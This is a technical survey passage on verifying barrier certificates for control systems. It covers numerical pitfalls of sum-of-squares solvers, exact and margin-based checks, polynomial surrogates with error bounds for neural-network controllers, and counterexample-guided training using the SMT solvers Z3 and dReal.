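Non-polynomial plants pose a similar difficulty. One can replace an angle θ with the variables s = sin θ and c = cos θ, whose derivatives are polynomial in s, c and θ̇, and enforce s² + c² = 1 with a multiplier of either sign. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) applies this technique, known as lifting, to robots. Neural controllers usually need a polynomial approximation with an error bound instead.

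### What the solver returns

*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives a short proof, for noisy systems, that an SOS certificate implies the barrier conditions. SOS polynomials are non-negative everywhere, and the polynomials that define each set are non-negative on that set, so the right-hand side of each identity is non-negative where the barrier conditions require it. This proof requires the identities to hold exactly, but the solver's output satisfies them only approximately.

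The simplex method can solve linear programs exactly, but Roux (2025) notes in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* that semidefinite programs have no equivalent method. Most solvers start from a positive semidefinite matrix that violates the equations and reduce the violation step by step until it is small enough, typically around 10⁻⁸ according to Martin-Dorel and Roux.

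An error of that size can invalidate a proof of a true statement. Suppose that in the example the solver returns the multiplier 2.00000001 instead of 2. Then −Ḃ − μB equals 2.00000001 − 0.00000001x², which is negative for |x| above about 14,142, so it is not a sum of squares. With μ = 1 the same expression is x² + 1, which remains a sum of squares after a small error in any coefficient. The cases differ because the Gram matrix for μ = 2 is diagonal with entries 2 and 0, on the boundary of the set of positive semidefinite matrices, while for μ = 1 it is the identity matrix, in the interior.

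The more serious danger is a "proof" of something false. A talk by Roux (2022), *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives a small case. A loop starts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5². Each pass sets x₁ to x₁x₂ and then sets x₂ to −x₁. Optimisation produced the supposed invariant p ≥ 0 with

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷x₁⁴ − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷x₂⁴.

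From the allowed starting point x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, three passes lead to roughly (−1.594, 1.594), where p is about −2.4, and the state then grows without limit. Roux remarks that such errors come "without warning". His 2025 slides also show a published degree-6 invariant, with 28 coefficients, that is false.

The solver's diagnostics can miss numerical errors that invalidate a certificate. When Dai and colleagues ran SOSTOOLS on a plant with two state variables, it reported a feasibility ratio of 1.0000 and no numerical errors, but a plot showed trajectories crossing the zero-level set towards the unsafe states. In their experience, the error grows with the size of the matrix and the degree of the polynomials. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, also list badly conditioned problems and problems with no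 strictly feasible solution as causes.

Peruffo and colleagues tested how often SOS candidates pass an independent check. SOSTOOLS, using polynomials of degree up to 4, produced candidates for five of eight benchmarks, taking 8 to 26 seconds for each. They then checked these candidates with Z3, an SMT solver that handles polynomials exactly. Z3 proved one candidate valid in 0.11 seconds, for a hybrid system with two state variables, and found a counterexample to another. It reached the 60-second limit on the other three, which were for systems with four, six and eight state variables.

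| Benchmark | SOSTOOLS | Z3 on the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Darboux | none found | – |
| Exponential | none found | – |
| Obstacle | none found | – |
| Polynomial | 8.1 s | refuted |
| Hybrid | 12.3 s | proved |
| 4 variables | 12.9 s | timed out |
| 6 variables | 16.6 s | timed out |
| 8 variables | 26.1 s | timed out |

Peruffo and colleagues blame the timeouts on the coefficients, which differ widely in magnitude and have many decimals, and they report that rounding did not help. They conclude that SOS programs are hard to use inside a loop with an SMT solver. The refuted candidate shows that the soundness gap is real. The timeouts are weaker evidence, because they leave open whether the candidates are valid. Z3 also had a harder job than necessary. It received only the candidate B and had to prove the conditions from scratch, although the SOS solver had also computed multipliers and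 Gram matrices that amount to an almost correct proof. (The same benchmarks served to test neural certificates trained against a solver's counterexamples.)

### Checking the result symbolically

Dai and colleagues keep the multipliers and treat the printed decimals of B and of each multiplier as exact numbers. Each condition then requires one fixed polynomial to be non-negative everywhere, which they check with an exact algorithm based on cylindrical algebraic decomposition. This technique divides the state space into finitely many cells on which the polynomials involved do not change sign, so the check needs no Gram matrix and has no rounding error.

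The running time of the general technique can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Dai and colleagues use a version specialised for non-negativity, which in their experience takes a few seconds for polynomials of degree up to 6 in fewer than five variables. On their four examples, the check took between 0.18 and 20.5 seconds. The slowest check was for a hybrid system with three state variables, and it took almost five times as long as finding the certificates. The benchmark of Peruffo and colleagues has eight variables, well above the number for which Dai and colleagues report checks of a few seconds.

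### Rounding to rational numbers

The second repair turns the approximate proof into an exact one. It rounds B and the multipliers to fractions, adjusts the Gram matrix so that the equations hold exactly, and checks in exact arithmetic that the matrix is still positive semidefinite. A proof assistant can then verify the result. Martin-Dorel and Roux describe several tools that work this way and note the drawback that the denominators can become very large during the computation.

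Rounding can also fail when the Gram matrix lies on the boundary of the set of positive semidefinite matrices, because the adjustment can push it outside. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, showed that the usual reduction of polynomial inequalities to semidefinite programs generally produces degenerate problems of this kind, which are difficult for numerical methods. Monniaux and Corbineau later developed a method for generating exact witnesses in such cases. Some semidefinite programs have no rational solution. For example, the matrices with rows (1, x), (x, 2) and (2x, 2), (2, x) are both positive semidefinite only when x = √2.

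When a certificate is a conserved quantity, small errors in its coefficients can invalidate the proof. For the circular system of the previous section, the certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 2 has Ḃ = 0. If numerical error changes the coefficient of x₂² to 1.00000001, Ḃ becomes 0.00000002·x₁x₂, which is positive in half of the plane. Rounding the coefficient back to 1 restores the proof.

### Leaving a margin for the error

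The third repair is to leave the error in place and prove that p is still a sum of squares. With B and the multipliers fixed at the values the solver returned, p is a specific polynomial. The solver's matrix Q gives p only approximately, but p = zᵀ(Q + E)z holds exactly for some symmetric matrix E. If no entry of E exceeds δ in magnitude and Q has s rows, then vᵀEv is at least −sδ·‖v‖² for every vector v. So if Q − sδI is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix, then Q + E is too, and p is a sum of squares. The SOS multipliers need the same check.

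Martin-Dorel and Roux do this in three steps. They check that every monomial of p is a product of two entries of z, and they compute a guaranteed bound δ on the coefficient differences. They then test Q − sδI with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a positive definite matrix and fails on a matrix with a negative eigenvalue. The test can run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic because a theorem by Siegfried Rump gives the amount to subtract from the diagonal to cover the rounding errors. That amount is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ for matrices of up to 1,000 rows with entries around 1, whereas sδ is about 10⁻⁵. The number of operations grows as s³, which adds little to the solver's computation.

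In the opening example, t = −3 gives a matrix with determinant 0, so it has no margin and the test fails for any positive δ. With t = −2, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.65, and the test succeeds for any δ up to about 0.2, which is more than ten million times the typical error.

The method therefore fails if the solver happens to return a matrix on the edge, even if better matrices exist. Roux and colleagues solve this with padding, requiring Q − sδI to be positive semidefinite in the semidefinite program itself. Roux takes δ from the solver's stopping threshold, which is known beforehand. The documentation of YALMIP, another optimisation toolbox, recommends in *Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions* dropping the objective and asking only for a feasible solution, because solvers then typically return one near the centre of the feasible set. That solution is no longer optimal, but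 a safety proof doesn't need an optimal one.

A margin does not help when every valid matrix is on the boundary of the positive semidefinite cone. Martin-Dorel and Roux acknowledge that their method usually proves only inequalities that hold with some slack, while exact rational methods may also prove sharp ones. The circular system therefore needs exact arithmetic.

Where there is slack, the method proves more conditions than competing methods. The benchmarks of Martin-Dorel and Roux include 18 candidate loop invariants, where the task is to prove the discrete-time barrier condition. Their program OSDP proved 8 of them. ValidSDP, a version that runs entirely inside the proof assistant Coq, proved 7 within the 900-second limit, and the method of Monniaux and Corbineau proved one. Of the 10 that OSDP did not prove, 3 are known to be false, 2 are known to be true and 5 are open. One proof,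 for a polynomial of degree 12 in four variables, took 56 seconds with OSDP and 502 seconds with ValidSDP. Most of the difference comes from emulating floating-point arithmetic inside Coq. Roux reported in December 2025 that ValidSDP works with the current release of Coq, now called Rocq.

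## Replacing a neural controller by a polynomial with an error bound

SOS programming needs a polynomial closed loop, and a neural controller rarely gives one. The usual remedy is to replace the controller π with a polynomial p, called a surrogate, and to treat the difference between them as a disturbance. This takes four steps:

1. Fit p to π on the domain.
2. Prove a bound ε such that |π(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε at every state x in the domain.
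3. Replace the closed loop with ẋ = f(x, p(x) + w), where w may take any value with |w| ≤ ε.
4. Find a function B that satisfies the derivative condition for every such w.

At each state x in the domain, the network's output π(x) equals p(x) + w, where w = π(x) − p(x) is one of the allowed disturbances. A condition that holds for every allowed w therefore holds for the network too. The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets do not involve the controller, so they stay the same. The method is sound if ε is a true bound on the approximation error, but it is incomplete because the disturbed system can behave in ways that the real one cannot.

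### A linear and a cubic surrogate

In the running example, the plant is ẋ = x + u, the controller is u = −2·tanh(x), and B = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate. On the domain |x| ≤ 2, the linear surrogate −1.2x has its largest error, about 0.47, at the ends, so ε = 0.48 is a valid bound. At x = 1, the disturbed state can then move outwards at a rate of 1 − 1.2 + 0.48 = 0.28, so the derivative condition fails.

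No other B works, because the disturbed system can reach the unsafe set. With w = 0.48 throughout, ẋ = −0.2x + 0.48 is positive from x = 0.5 to x = 2. The best linear fit, about −1.16x, lowers the error only to 0.40 and fails for the same reason.

The cubic surrogate −1.8x + 0.22x³ has an error below 0.15, and its largest error, 0.148, occurs near x = 1.46. The Lie derivative is now Ḃ = 2x(−0.8x + 0.22x³ + w), and this identity proves the derivative condition:

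−Ḃ − 0.1 = 5(0.0225 − w²) + (0.2125 − 0.44x²)(x² − 1) + (5w² − 2xw + 0.9475x²).

The term 5(0.0225 − w²) encodes the error bound |w| ≤ 0.15. Since 0.0225 = 0.15², it is non-negative whenever the bound holds. Ḃ is linear in w, so the left side contains −2xw but no w², and a sum of squares cannot contain the product xw without a w² term. Subtracting 5w² here allows the last bracket to contain +5w².

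The term (0.2125 − 0.44x²)(x² − 1) is a multiplier times B, so it vanishes on the zero-level set. The left side contains −0.44x⁴, which has to come from this term because no sum of squares has a negative leading term. The last bracket equals 5(w − 0.2x)² + 0.7475x², which is a sum of squares. Therefore, Ḃ ≤ −0.1 wherever B = 0 and |w| ≤ 0.15.

This proof has a lot of slack. The Gram matrix of the last bracket is positive definite, so small solver errors do not invalidate the proof. At x = ±1, Ḃ is at most −1.16 + 2ε, so B would remain valid for any error bound ε below 0.58.

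The domain matters as much as the polynomial's degree. On |x| ≤ 1.5, the linear surrogate −1.37x has an error below 0.26, and the proof succeeds because 1 − 1.37 + 0.26 = −0.11 < 0. Restricting the domain is valid because B is positive at ±1.5.

### How to prove the error bound

The simplest proof combines a grid with a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the outputs at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. On |x| ≤ 2, the controller has L = 2 and the cubic has L = 1.8, so the error between them has L at most 3.8. If the grid points are 0.001 apart, every state is within 0.0005 of one of them, and the error changes by at most 3.8 · 0.0005 = 0.0019 over that distance. The largest error on the grid is about 0.148, so the error is below 0.15 everywhere. With only 41 grid points, the same argument gives ε = 0.34, which is still below the 0.58 that B tolerates.

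*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of bound to enclose the reachable states of a closed loop with a neural controller. It computes L as a product of one constant per layer, which can overestimate L. For the ReLU controller 2 − 2·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), the product is 4, although the slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude. To reduce the overestimate, ReachNN first bounds the inputs to each neuron. For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays between 1.5 and 2 has a slope of at most about 0.18, compared with the general bound of 1.

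The grid grows quickly with the number of inputs. For L = 2, a domain of width 4 in each variable and an extra error of at most 0.01 from the grid, the rule of Huang and colleagues requires 800 points for one variable, 1.3 million for two and 2.7 billion for three. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) instead computes Lipschitz constants for particular directions and uses branch and bound to split the input set until the bounds are as accurate as required.

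The error of a Bernstein polynomial approximation can be bounded without a grid of test points. For a function of one input x, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is a weighted average of the function's values at d + 1 equally spaced points, with weights that are polynomials in x. With m inputs, the polynomial has a degree dⱼ for each input, and its error is at most (L/2)·r·√(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ), where L is the function's Lipschitz constant and r is the length of the domain's widest side.

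For the running example at degree 3, this formula gives an error bound of 2.31, which is more than the controller's output ever reaches. The true error of that Bernstein polynomial is about 0.43, still almost three times that of the fitted cubic. Reducing the bound to 0.15 would take degree 712. Huang and colleagues also find the formula too conservative in practice, so they keep the Bernstein polynomial as their surrogate but bound its error with the grid. Any polynomial can serve as p in a barrier proof, so one can use a better fit and bound its error separately.

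A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that encloses the remainder. Building one requires derivatives, so Huang and colleagues rule it out for ReLU networks. Taylor models also work poorly over wide domains. The cubic Taylor polynomial of the running controller at 0, −2x + (2/3)x³, is off by about 3.3 at x = 2. Higher degrees do not help there, because the Taylor series of tanh converges only for |x| < π/2 ≈ 1.57. The remedy is to split the domain and use a separate expansion on each part.

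Interval bounds enclose the controller's output in a constant range, about [−1.93, 1.93] for the running example, and so ignore how the output depends on x. Huang and colleagues compared interval bounds with Bernstein polynomial surrogates on a system with two state variables and a controller that mixed ReLU and tanh neurons. With intervals, the computed sets grew until they exceeded the tool's tolerance at 25 steps, whereas with the polynomial surrogate they proved that the system reaches its goal.

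For a ReLU network and a linear p, a mixed-integer program can find the error exactly. The difference between the two functions is linear on each piece of the network, so the error is largest at a corner of some piece. For the ReLU controller above and p = −1.2x, we only need to check x = ±1 and x = ±2, and the largest error is 0.8, at ±1. A larger network has too many corners to list, so the program uses a binary variable for each neuron to record the sign of its input. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

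### From reachable sets to barrier certificates

ReachNN's results show how small an ε is achievable on small input sets. Its first benchmark is the system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u·x₂² − x₁, in which u stays constant for 0.2 time units after each reading of the state. The task is to prove that the system enters a goal region after 35 steps. Every controller has 20 neurons per hidden layer:

| Activations | Degree per variable | ε | Result | Time |
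|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0.0010 | proved | 3,184 s |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 0.0077 | proved | 779 s |
| Tanh | 3 | 0.0117 | not proved | – |
| ReLU and tanh | 3 | 0.0151 | proved | 589 s |

Huang and colleagues blame their failures mainly on large approximation errors. But the tanh controller failed even though its ε was smaller than the mixed controller's, so ε alone does not explain the outcome. The closed loop's dynamics also affect how fast errors grow.

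A reachability tool can fit a new polynomial at every step, over the small set of states the system may occupy at that step. A barrier proof uses a single polynomial, which must be accurate on the whole domain or at least near the zero-level set, but the error does not accumulate from step to step.

In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations*, Sha, Chen and colleagues (2021) search for candidate certificates on the surrogate system and then use an SMT solver to identify the real ones. If the solver's formula contains the network itself, a wrong ε leads only to rejected candidates, but the solver then has to handle the activations that the surrogate was meant to remove.

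*An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) uses the surrogate for the proof itself and retrains the controller when the proof fails. Its tool, SRLBC, trains a controller by reinforcement learning, replaces it with a Bernstein polynomial plus an error term, and searches for B with a multiplier for the error, as in the cubic example. The resulting problem is bilinear, and SRLBC solves it with PENBMI, a solver for non-convex problems.

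The search also maximises the set of initial states for which a certificate exists. If this set is too small, SRLBC adjusts B to separate the required initial set from the unsafe set, then retrains the controller with a penalty for violating the derivative condition of the adjusted B.

In one example the plant is a Van der Pol oscillator, ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂ + u, on the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 3. The initial set is a disc with squared radius 1.21. With a cubic surrogate and ε = 0.05, the first controller yielded a certificate for a disc with squared radius 0.81. After one round of retraining, the certified disc had squared radius 1.22, which covers the initial set.

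SRLBC solved all 12 of its benchmarks in at most three rounds. An earlier tool, nncontroller, trains the controller and a neural barrier together and checks them with an SMT solver. It solved eight of the benchmarks within its limit of 10,000 seconds and failed on all four systems with more than five state variables. On the eight benchmarks that both tools solved, SRLBC took 92 seconds on average and nncontroller took 323. SRLBC also solved a system with 12 state variables in 54,314 seconds, or about 15 hours.

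These times include training, and the comparison lists the network sizes but not the degree or error of the surrogates. It therefore measures how well the whole loop works, but not how accurate an approximation the proofs needed. PENBMI's solution is numerical, so it needs an exact check or a margin, like any other SOS result.

In the later paper *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning* (2024), Zhao, Qi and colleagues keep the polynomial surrogate but change how B is found. They learn a candidate B first, then solve three feasibility problems with linear matrix inequalities, the constraints of semidefinite programs, instead of using an SMT query. These problems are convex because B is already fixed.

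*Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combines a polynomial enclosure of the controller with a neural barrier verified by SOS. When the proof fails, the method feeds the invalid barrier back into training as a penalty. The paper reports results for systems with up to 12 state variables, the same maximum as SRLBC in 2021.

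### Encoding each activation by polynomial inequalities

An alternative is to leave the network as it is and describe each neuron by polynomial equations and inequalities. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses the fact that y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Each neuron's output becomes an extra variable in the SOS program, with multipliers for its three constraints. No error bound ε is needed because the constraints describe the network exactly.

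Korda uses this encoding to prove stability in discrete time, but the same constraints can be used in a barrier condition. In discrete time, the certificate may also depend on the neurons' outputs, which makes it piecewise polynomial in x. In continuous time, this dependence would give the certificate kinks, which a polynomial B in x alone avoids.

An exact encoding does not guarantee that a proof exists at a given degree. Korda proves that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability, even for linear plants with ReLU controllers, so no computable formula can give the required size of the semidefinite program in advance. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes verification with SOS relaxations of ReLU networks as sound but incomplete.

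Tanh and sigmoid have no exact description of this kind, so their encodings are relaxations. In the running example, let y = tanh(x). On |x| ≤ 1.5, y lies between 0.6x and x, which means that (x − y)(y − 0.6x) ≥ 0. This is enough to prove the derivative condition for B = x² − 1:

−Ḃ = 4xy − 2x² = 5(x − y)(y − 0.6x) + 5(y − 0.4x)² + 0.2x².

Every term on the right is non-negative on the domain, and the last term equals 0.2 where B = 0. This proof has degree 2, whereas the cubic surrogate needed degree 4. But on |x| ≤ 2, the lower bound on y drops to about 0.482x. At x = 1, y = 0.482 satisfies this bound but gives Ḃ ≈ +0.07, so the proof fails on this domain, although the cubic surrogate succeeds there.

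*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) addresses this conservatism by changing the activation. It introduces two functions that resemble common smooth activations but have an exact polynomial description. One function with this property is y = z/√(1 + z²), which is S-shaped like tanh and satisfies y²(1 + z²) = z² and yz ≥ 0. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a broad class of recurrent networks. Both papers concern stability, and the new activations help only if the designer can choose the architecture, since an existing tanh controller would need retraining.

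The main cost of encoding is size. A surrogate adds one variable w per control input, however large the network is, while the ReLU encoding adds one variable per neuron. For a plant with two state variables and one input, the largest Gram matrix has this many rows if the solver does not exploit sparsity:

| Method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, any network | 4 | 10 | 20 |
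| Encoding, 40 neurons | 43 | 946 | 14,190 |
| Encoding, 300 neurons | 303 | 46,056 | 4,682,360 |

Encoding is therefore practical for large networks only at low degree or with sparsity. Korda reports examples with up to 50 state variables and several hundred neurons. The surrogate has a smaller matrix but a higher degree, since the degree of p carries over into Ḃ. The disturbance w can also take its worst value at every state, although the network's true error is often much smaller.

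### Where the approximation breaks down

The number of inputs limits both the surrogate and the grid used to check it. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 in each of 12 variables has total degree 24 and 531,441 coefficients, each computed from one evaluation of the network. A polynomial of low total degree has fewer coefficients, but its error may be larger, and a bound on that error must still be proved.

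Controllers that change sharply are hard to approximate with a polynomial, even with one input. For example, u = −2·tanh(10x) switches from nearly 2 to nearly −2 between x = −0.2 and x = 0.2, and the best cubic on |x| ≤ 2 has an error of about 1.2. The proof still succeeds for B = x² − 1 because the cubic's inward push at x = 1 more than outweighs the disturbance.

The proof fails if the initial states are |x| ≤ 0.1 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.2. At x = 0.15 the true state moves inwards at a rate of about 1.66, but when the approximation error is treated as a disturbance, the state can move outwards at about 0.8. Restricting the domain to |x| ≤ 0.2 works here because on that interval the controller is a rescaled copy of the original one, and a cubic fits it well. With more state variables, the controller's sharp transition may run through the whole domain, and the proof then needs many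 pieces or a high degree.

A more serious failure occurs when ε is only an estimate. Suppose the running controller has a narrow spike, produced by three ReLU neurons, that adds 0.6 to its output at x = 1 and nothing outside the interval from 0.995 to 1.005. A test at points 0.01 apart, including 0.995 and 1.005, misses the spike, so the estimate stays below 0.15. The identity for the cubic still holds, but it proves nothing about this controller. At x = 1 the true Lie derivative is about +0.15, so x² − 1 is no longer a barrier certificate. In this one-dimensional system the state still turns back before it reaches 2. With two or more state variables, a trajectory could escape where the Lie derivative is positive.

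A proved Lipschitz constant rules this out, because the spike raises L above 100 and the grid bound rises with it. An L estimated from sampled slopes does not rule it out, since the samples can miss the spike too. The bound also has to hold wherever the proof uses it. SRLBC's definition of safety does not cover what a trajectory does after it leaves the domain, and the surrogate is not valid there either.

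The ε of 0.05 stated for the Van der Pol example cannot come from the Bernstein formula that *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems* cites. The printed cubic rises by 2.23 between the states (−3, 2) and (−3, 3), so any controller within 0.05 of it has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.1. For that constant and degree 3 in each variable, the formula gives a bound above 5. If the stated value is instead the largest error among sampled states, the certificate is proven for the surrogate system but is only a candidate for the system with the neural controller.

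Such a candidate can often still be verified easily. With B fixed, one can compute the largest error it tolerates, as with the 0.58 above, and then prove that the network's error is smaller.

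## Training against counterexamples from an SMT solver

If a polynomial surrogate replaces the network in the proof, the certificate must hold despite the approximation error. The alternative is to put the network itself into the barrier conditions and use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, to search for a state that violates them.

### The loop

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) comes from program synthesis, and Peruffo and colleagues apply it to neural barrier certificates:

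1. Draw random samples from the initial set, the unsafe set and the domain.
2. Train a network B to satisfy the barrier conditions at the samples.
3. Ask the solver for a state that violates a condition.
4. If none exists, B is a barrier certificate and the loop stops. Otherwise, add the state to the samples and return to step 2.

In principle, a solver could search in a single query for network weights that satisfy the conditions at every state, but the weights would then be variables of the formula. For a barrier network with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, which has 41 weights and biases, the query would have 43 variables, whereas checking one fixed candidate involves only two. Ratschan (2018), in *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, notes that existing decision procedures can handle only a few variables in practice. Kong, Solar-Lezama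 and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, describe a solver for such "exists-forall" queries that runs a counterexample loop internally.

### The loss function

The training loss has one term for each barrier condition. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, each sample x adds one of these penalties:

- ReLU(B(x) + ε₁) if x is an initial state;
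- ReLU(ε₂ − B(x)) if x is an unsafe state;
- ReLU(Ḃ(x) + ε₃) if x is close to the zero-level set.

Each penalty is zero when its condition holds with margin ε and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. The margins are meant to keep the conditions true at states between the samples.

The derivative condition applies only where B = 0, and a random sample almost never lands there. In the running example, B = x² − 1 is zero only at x = ±1, and none of 500 random samples from |x| ≤ 2 will hit either point exactly. A loss that used only samples with B(x) = 0 would therefore not penalize violations of the derivative condition.

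The usual remedy is to apply the term on a belt, the set of states where |B(x)| ≤ β. With β = 0.1, the belt around x = ±1 contains about 5 percent of the domain, or 25 of the 500 samples. Ratschan instead trains on pairs of states from the same simulated trajectory and requires that no trajectory lead from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B ≥ 0. This needs no belt because many trajectories cross the zero-level set even though no sample lies on it.

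The belt's width depends on the scale of B. The function 1000·(x² − 1) describes the same region as x² − 1, but its belt is about a thousand times narrower and usually contains none of the 500 samples. The derivative penalty is then zero whatever the derivative is. Peruffo and colleagues found that, for any β, training makes the penalty zero in this way, producing candidates whose belts contain no samples.

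They respond by rewarding good samples in the belt instead of penalising bad ones. Their derivative term lowers the loss for each belt sample where B is decreasing, up to a fixed maximum, so an empty belt does not lower the loss. They also make the belt asymmetric, so that it covers every sample with B ≥ −0.1, including states far outside the region.

The drawback is that a belt sample where Ḃ is clearly positive contributes nothing to the loss or its gradient, so when the solver returns such a state, this term doesn't push the network to correct it. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) returns to a term that penalises positive derivatives and, with a leaky ReLU, slightly rewards negative ones.

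Peruffo and colleagues also add a small reward to the terms for the initial and unsafe sets. With penalties alone, training stops as soon as every sample is barely correct, and the solver easily finds violations between the samples. The reward has a slope of 10⁻⁴, so incorrect samples dominate the loss until they are fixed. It saturates so that training can't keep lowering the loss by making B ever more negative on the initial set.

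The printed formulas put the offset on the wrong side. With the stated offset of 0.1, an initial state with B = 0.05 violates the condition on initial states but incurs no penalty. This may be a misprint. It doesn't affect soundness, because the solver checks the exact condition.

### Networks that suit the solver

Peruffo and colleagues make verification easier by choosing activations that turn the barrier network into an explicit polynomial, which the solver can process directly. They split a hidden layer into groups and raise the neurons of the j-th group to the power j. With five neurons and order 5, the neurons output the first to fifth powers, respectively, of five linear expressions in x.

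Depth makes this computationally demanding, because degrees multiply when polynomials are composed. Two layers of order 3 give degree 9. (The paper gives the degree of k layers of order γ as kγ, but it is γᵏ.) Peruffo and colleagues therefore alternate polynomial layers with linear ones, which do not raise the degree. The linear layers add nothing that a single layer with enough neurons could not represent, but in the researchers' experience they make training more reliable.

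Edwards and colleagues also round the network's coefficients before the check, because very small coefficients, around 10⁻⁸, can slow the solver. This is sound because the tool returns the same rounded function that the solver checks.

### What the solver checks

The solver searches for a counterexample, so its input is the negation of the barrier conditions:

(x is initial and B(x) > 0) or (x is unsafe and B(x) ≤ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0).

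Peruffo and colleagues wrote > in the last part, which is the flaw that lets x³ pass. Edwards and colleagues, whose tool extends FOSSIL, use the correct form.

Peruffo and colleagues check the parts for the initial and unsafe sets before the derivative part, which is the bottleneck because it contains a longer expression and its solutions can only lie on the thin set where B = 0. If either of the first two parts yields a counterexample, the verifier skips the derivative part and training resumes.

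If the derivative part reaches the 60-second limit, the verifier replaces B = 0 with |B| < 0.05 and tries again. Every solution of the original formula also solves this relaxed one, so if the relaxed formula has no solution, the candidate is valid. But a solution of the relaxed formula may be spurious. In the running example, B = x² − 3.64 is a valid certificate, since its derivative where B = 0 is about −0.023. Yet the relaxed formula has a solution at x = 1.92, where B is about 0.046 and Ḃ is about +0.016.

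A single counterexample gives the learner little information. Running the solver again to find a different state is slow, and the new state may be almost identical to the first. Because B is continuous, states near a counterexample probably violate the condition too, so Peruffo and colleagues instead generate random points around it. They then move each point along the gradient to increase the violation. This step takes little computation because training software already computes such gradients.

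### Z3, dReal and the tolerance δ

Z3 treats polynomials exactly, so its "sat" and "unsat" answers are both reliable. But it cannot handle exponentials or trigonometric functions, and so cannot handle controllers with tanh neurons. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, note that no solver can decide all formulas over the reals once sine is allowed, and they propose an approximate version of the problem that can be solved.

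The approximate version uses a positive tolerance δ. To weaken a formula by δ is to relax each comparison by that amount, so that B = 0 becomes |B| ≤ δ and Ḃ ≥ 0 becomes Ḃ ≥ −δ. The solver must return one of two answers:

- "unsat" means that the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat" means that the weakened formula has a solution.

Both statements can be true at once, and the solver may then return either. If all variables are bounded, this problem is decidable for polynomials, exponentials, sine and many other functions. The proof resembles the grid argument for surrogate errors. The functions are uniformly continuous on a bounded domain, so one can choose a grid fine enough that they change by less than δ/4 between neighbouring points. One then evaluates the formula at each grid point.

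dReal is a solver of this kind. In practice it does not use a uniform grid but interval constraint propagation. It starts with a box that contains the whole domain, computes bounds on each expression over the box, discards parts where the bounds rule out a solution, and splits the rest. If nothing remains, the answer is "unsat".

An "unsat" answer therefore proves that the candidate is a barrier certificate, despite the tolerance. A "δ-sat" answer is inconclusive, because the returned state may violate the barrier conditions or only come within the tolerance of violating them. For B = x² − 3.64 and δ = 0.02, the weakened formula holds at x = 1.91, where B is about 0.008 and Ḃ is about −0.016, so dReal may return "δ-sat" for this valid certificate. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the value that Peruffo and colleagues use, the weakened formula has no solution, so dReal must return "unsat".

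dReal may reject a valid certificate however small the tolerance δ is. For example, B = x² − 0.25 is also valid, but it equals 0 at the initial state x = 0.5. dReal weakens the negated condition on the initial set, B > 0, to B ≥ −δ, which holds at x = 0.5 for every δ. Training with a margin on the initial set avoids such candidates.

Gao and colleagues argue that "δ-sat" answers are useful in themselves, since a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. That is reasonable when the formula describes only the system's behaviour, but a barrier check also involves the candidate. The δ-sat answer for x² − 3.64 shows that this candidate has little margin, although the system is safe and x² − 1 proves it with a wide margin.

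All of this assumes that the solver has no bugs. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) reports that dReal can produce logical proofs of its answers, which an interactive theorem prover can check.

### Why the loop may not stop

Spurious counterexamples slow the loop but do not affect soundness, since the loop accepts a candidate only after the solver returns "unsat". Peruffo and colleagues consider them helpful, because training on a point that nearly violates a condition gives the next candidate more margin. But Edwards and colleagues point out that these counterexamples can keep the loop running even when the current candidate is valid.

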